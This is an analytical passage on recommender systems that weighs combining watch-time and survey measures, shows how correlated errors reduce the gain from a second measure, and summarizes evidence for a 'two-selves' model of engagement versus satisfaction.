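A platform can require a video to do well on both engagement and surveys, rather than replace engagement with surveys. Suppose 5% of poor videos get a misleadingly high prediction for watch time, and 5% get one for survey answers. If these errors are independent, only 0.25% of poor videos get misleadingly high predictions on both. If the survey model mostly reproduces watch time, nearly 5% do, and the second measure adds almost no protection.

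The same holds for the average of the two measures. Suppose each measure equals satisfaction plus an error and has a correlation of 0.5 with satisfaction, everything follows a normal distribution, and the platform picks the top 1% of videos.

| Correlation between the errors | Correlation of the average with satisfaction | Gain in satisfaction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.69 |
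| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

With either measure alone, the gain would be 1.33. In this example, adding the second measure never lowers the gain, but it helps much less when the two measures' errors overlap.

Some errors affect only watch time or only survey answers, while others affect both. A sleeping viewer adds hours of watch time but doesn't rate the video, and someone who taps the wrong star doesn't change watch time. But a viewer who believes a false video watches it to the end and gives it five stars, so combining the measures strengthens the case for recommending it. The errors can also become more alike once creators try to raise both measures.

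The reply is therefore convincing for accidental errors, but weaker for errors that people create deliberately or that affect both measures. Google's reward-shaping test supports it to some extent, because dislikes and dismissals fell when the recommender optimized for both engagement and predicted satisfaction. But the test lasted little more than a month, which may be too short for video makers to adapt.

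### Which predictions have support

| Condition | Prediction of the two-selves model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better content, with no more temptation | Engagement and satisfaction both rise | Both rose when Google improved YouTube's ranking model |
| More content that is hard to stop watching | Engagement rises, satisfaction falls | Indirect: people paid for limits on their own use |
| Long series of low value | Engagement rises, satisfaction falls | No direct test |
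| Value and temptation rise together | Both measures rise at first, then diverge | A hint among Facebook posts with very high reach |
| Utility falls below zero | Users quit abruptly | Anecdotes, but no published experiment |

The favourable prediction has the most direct evidence, at least partly because companies decide which tests to publish. Two selves aren't needed to explain Google's result, since more accurate predictions could raise both engagement and reported satisfaction. The self-control experiment is stronger evidence for the impulsive self, but it measured how long people used whole apps, not how a recommender's choices affected that time.

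Agarwal and colleagues consider abrupt quitting unrealistic and expect people to visit gradually less often, as users of Bing's degraded search did. But a gradual decline in total visits wouldn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, because people have different alternatives. In the prank catalogue, users stay away if W is greater than 1.23. As a platform makes its content more moreish, this threshold falls, and the people with the most else to do quit first. Total visits decline gradually even though each person stops suddenly. Meanwhile, the remaining users' sessions keep getting longer.
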